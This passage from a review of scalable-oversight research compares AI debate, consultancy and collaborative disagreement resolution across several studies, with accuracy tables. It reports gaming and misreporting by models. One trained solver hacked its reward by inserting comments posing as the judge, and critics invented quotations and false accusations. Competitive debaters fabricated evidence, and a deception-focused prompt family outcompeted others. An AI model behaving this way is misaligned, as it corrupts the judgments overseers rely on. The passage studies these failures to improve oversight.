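| **Code: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B** | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| **Code: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B** | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| **Code: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B** | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| **Maths: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B** | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
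| **Maths: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B** | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| **Maths: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B** | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the first three rows, debate beats consultancy by 14 to 16 points. It mainly stops judges from approving wrong solutions, and seldom makes them reject correct ones. The maths results are less impressive compared with the first column. With gpt-oss, the judge did just as well with the bare solution as after a debate, so debate beats consultancy only because the adviser's defence misled the judge. The weakest judge did better with the bare solution than after a full debate.

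Elasky and colleagues find that debate helped in code and logic when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. When the gpt-oss judge ruled correctly on code, it had checked the solution for itself in 82% of the sampled consultancies but only 31% of the debates. The successful judges checked in at least 88% of both consultancies and debates. The study can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two.

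Those rates cover only correct rulings. According to the online account, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, and the judges probably often accepted the critic's opinion without scrutinising it. The successful judges also scored within three points of their critics, so they benefited from opinions better than their own but added little to them.

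This helps explain why rebuttals added nothing. Once the critic has named an input that makes a program fail, the judge can test it, and further speeches give the judge little else to check. For the three successful pairs in code and logic, the judge gave the same ruling with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. The critic was also free to agree and had not been trained to win, so there were few bluffs for a rebuttal to expose. One reader objected that this setup is a way of organizing a grader, not adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial.

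### Debaters trained to win

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models are trained to win. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as judge and its verdicts as the reward. This kind of training can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its grader's mistakes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

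Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

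Training did not make the critic an honest inquirer. Under one set of instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on getting them rejected, and by late in training it rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to hack the judge during training unless the rules restrain them. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake.

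Rebuttals did help when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge's rulings more reliable and the solver more accurate. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Rebuttals therefore seem most useful when the critic makes false claims that the judge can't detect alone.

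Kenton and colleagues report that a similar experiment by Wells and others also made solvers more accurate, but its critic increasingly exploited the judge. Both experiments used maths problems, where a false objection is easier to expose than in a dispute about whether a research plan is sensible.

### Selecting for persuasion or for truth

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that training debaters to win can also make judges more accurate. The debates were about stories the judges could not read. In the 2025 thesis *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, Reedi asks whether rewarding persuasion works better than rewarding truth.

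Reedi evolved the prompts given to models rather than training the models themselves. The first generation had 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Models using these prompts debated questions about stories the judge couldn't see. Over 20 generations, Reedi repeatedly dropped the worse half of the prompts in most families and had a language model write variations on the rest. In the persuasion contest, a prompt scored when the model using it convinced the judge of its assigned answer, whether right or wrong. In the truth contest, opposing prompts were scored as a pair and earned points when the judge chose the right answer.

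*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports that the difference between accuracy on old and new questions was up to 13.94% smaller for the persuasive prompts than for the truth-selected prompts. The persuasive prompts also matched or exceeded the truth-selected prompts' accuracy on new questions, so the smaller difference doesn't simply reflect lower scores.

This is weak evidence against rewarding truth in general. Some contests used only three, five or ten questions, so a pair could succeed with tricks that worked only on those questions. In the truth contest, one prompt had to defend the wrong answer, and the pair scored when that defense failed. The contest may therefore have rewarded arguing badly for the wrong side, which is of little use on new questions. Persuasive prompts had to argue both sides against improving opponents. They were not necessarily honest,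 since in one run the deception family overtook the rationality family in the last two generations.

Persuasion is safer if debaters argue better for what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using 145 moral and other subjective questions. They first recorded which answer each of four models consistently gave, then had the models debate both sides with a weaker model as judge. All four won more often when defending their own answer. However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing their origin, it rated those against the debater's own answer as clearer and more relevant.

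Carro and colleagues take the first result as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever argued for it. If the judge and the debaters tended to share opinions, debaters would win more often with their own answers even if they argued both sides equally well. The questions also have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the judge became more accurate. When the researchers described a judge with opposing views, the models often chose to defend the judge's opinion instead of their own.

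### Advisers who may change their minds

Debaters who must defend a fixed answer can't concede even when they see their mistake. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let debaters concede, using a five-step procedure that borrows from double crux.

1. Two advisers answer a question independently and give their reasons.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux.
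3. Each reconsiders, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. The judge reads the exchange and answers.

The advisers can agree on the right answer, agree on a wrong one, or fail to agree. Jiang and colleagues tested two pairs of advisers on 620 expert-level questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, using only questions that exactly one adviser initially got right. The table gives average accuracy for two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

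| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge alone** | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| **Debate** | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| **Two independent advisers** | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| **Disagreement resolution** | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| **Stronger adviser's first answer** | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate by 12.9 points on average, and in ten of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and benchmark. Judges also did better after reading two independent cases than after reading a debate. But debate was a weak baseline. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge could have scored about 50% by guessing.

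Almost all of the gain came from the advisers. They reached agreement on an answer to at least 96% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted that answer at least 99.5% of the time. Its accuracy was therefore almost the same as the rate at which the advisers agreed on the correct answer. In roughly a third of cases, they agreed on a wrong answer and the judge adopted it.

How well the advisers corrected each other depended on which models were paired. The published shares of each kind of move imply that GPT-4o gave up its answer 86% of the time when it was right and 87% when it was wrong, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 44% and 49% of the time. Neither was much more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, and together they did worse than Claude's first answers. Kimi K2, however, gave up 27% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, and the pair that included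 it did slightly better than its stronger member alone.

Collaboration lost its advantage over debate with stronger judges, who scored about three points higher after a debate. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest, and say that a dishonest one would threaten both procedures similarly. They did not test this claim, and collaboration may well be more vulnerable, because a liar who convinces its partner leaves the judge with unanimous advice, whereas a debate opponent has to keep objecting.

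### Competition, consensus and collaboration

Advisers who try to agree may also drop objections that the judge needs to hear. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) separates seeking agreement from seeking truth. Its debaters look for mistakes in another model's work under one of three instructions: win, reach consensus, or supply whatever evidence is missing. The collaborative version also checks quotations against the source and asks debaters to look for flaws in their own claims.

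The scores are out of 100 and give more weight to finding every mistake than to avoiding false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone. With Llama 3.1 as its partner, it scored 62.1 in competition, 82.1 when seeking consensus and 83.5 in collaboration. With a much weaker partner, it scored 42.9, 76.9 and 79.4 respectively, all below its score alone. Competitive debaters made up evidence and overstated their confidence, while consensus-seekers mostly repeated each other.

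Chen and colleagues also prove that competition can leave a judge no better informed. If the judge ignores the debaters, they have no reason to say anything informative, and if they say nothing informative, the judge is right to ignore them. The paper's ranking of the three methods compares the worst equilibrium of competition with the best equilibrium of collaboration, so the result partly follows from that choice. The judge in the experiments was usually the same model as one of the debaters, so the results also provide less evidence about weak judges than Jiang and colleagues' do.

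### Conformity

In many systems that researchers call multi-agent debate, several models exchange answers, revise them and then vote or agree, without a judge. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no accepted definition of the term. They warn that comparisons between studies are unreliable when researchers don't state their design choices.

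Such discussions can make a group less accurate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* finds that models often abandon correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and that accuracy can fall even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that grade answers, the best debate was 87.04% accurate, while the best single judge was 89.55% accurate. A vote among three of the top judges was only slightly better, at 89.61%, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

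*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured conformity among judges who discussed a debate after reading it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%.

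Following a majority is reasonable if its members reached their views independently, but copies of one model probably share its mistakes. In panels of seven copies, judges who were alone or outnumbered gave up correct answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones only 8.6%. In panels of different models, such judges gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

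### People as judges

Carro and colleagues also tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims, and neither had special access to the answer. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterwards. In the consultancy group, where the adviser defended the false claim half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

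The improvement after debate is statistically significant but partly reflects a low starting point. With two claims to choose from, guessing at random after the debate would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50%. The final scores of the two groups differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with fewer than 100 people in each. Another group, which later discussed the debate, rose from 52% to 63% after reading it, though this gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. The discussion brought no further gain, and combining individual votes worked better, reaching 62.5%, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence.

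Debate improved the accuracy of AI judges less consistently. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both already answered most questions correctly before the debate, so they had more right answers to lose than mistakes to fix. That doesn't explain why the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

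People's confidence after a debate was a useful guide to whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. A judge like Carole could choose to rule only when she was at least that confident, but she would then leave almost three quarters of the cases undecided.
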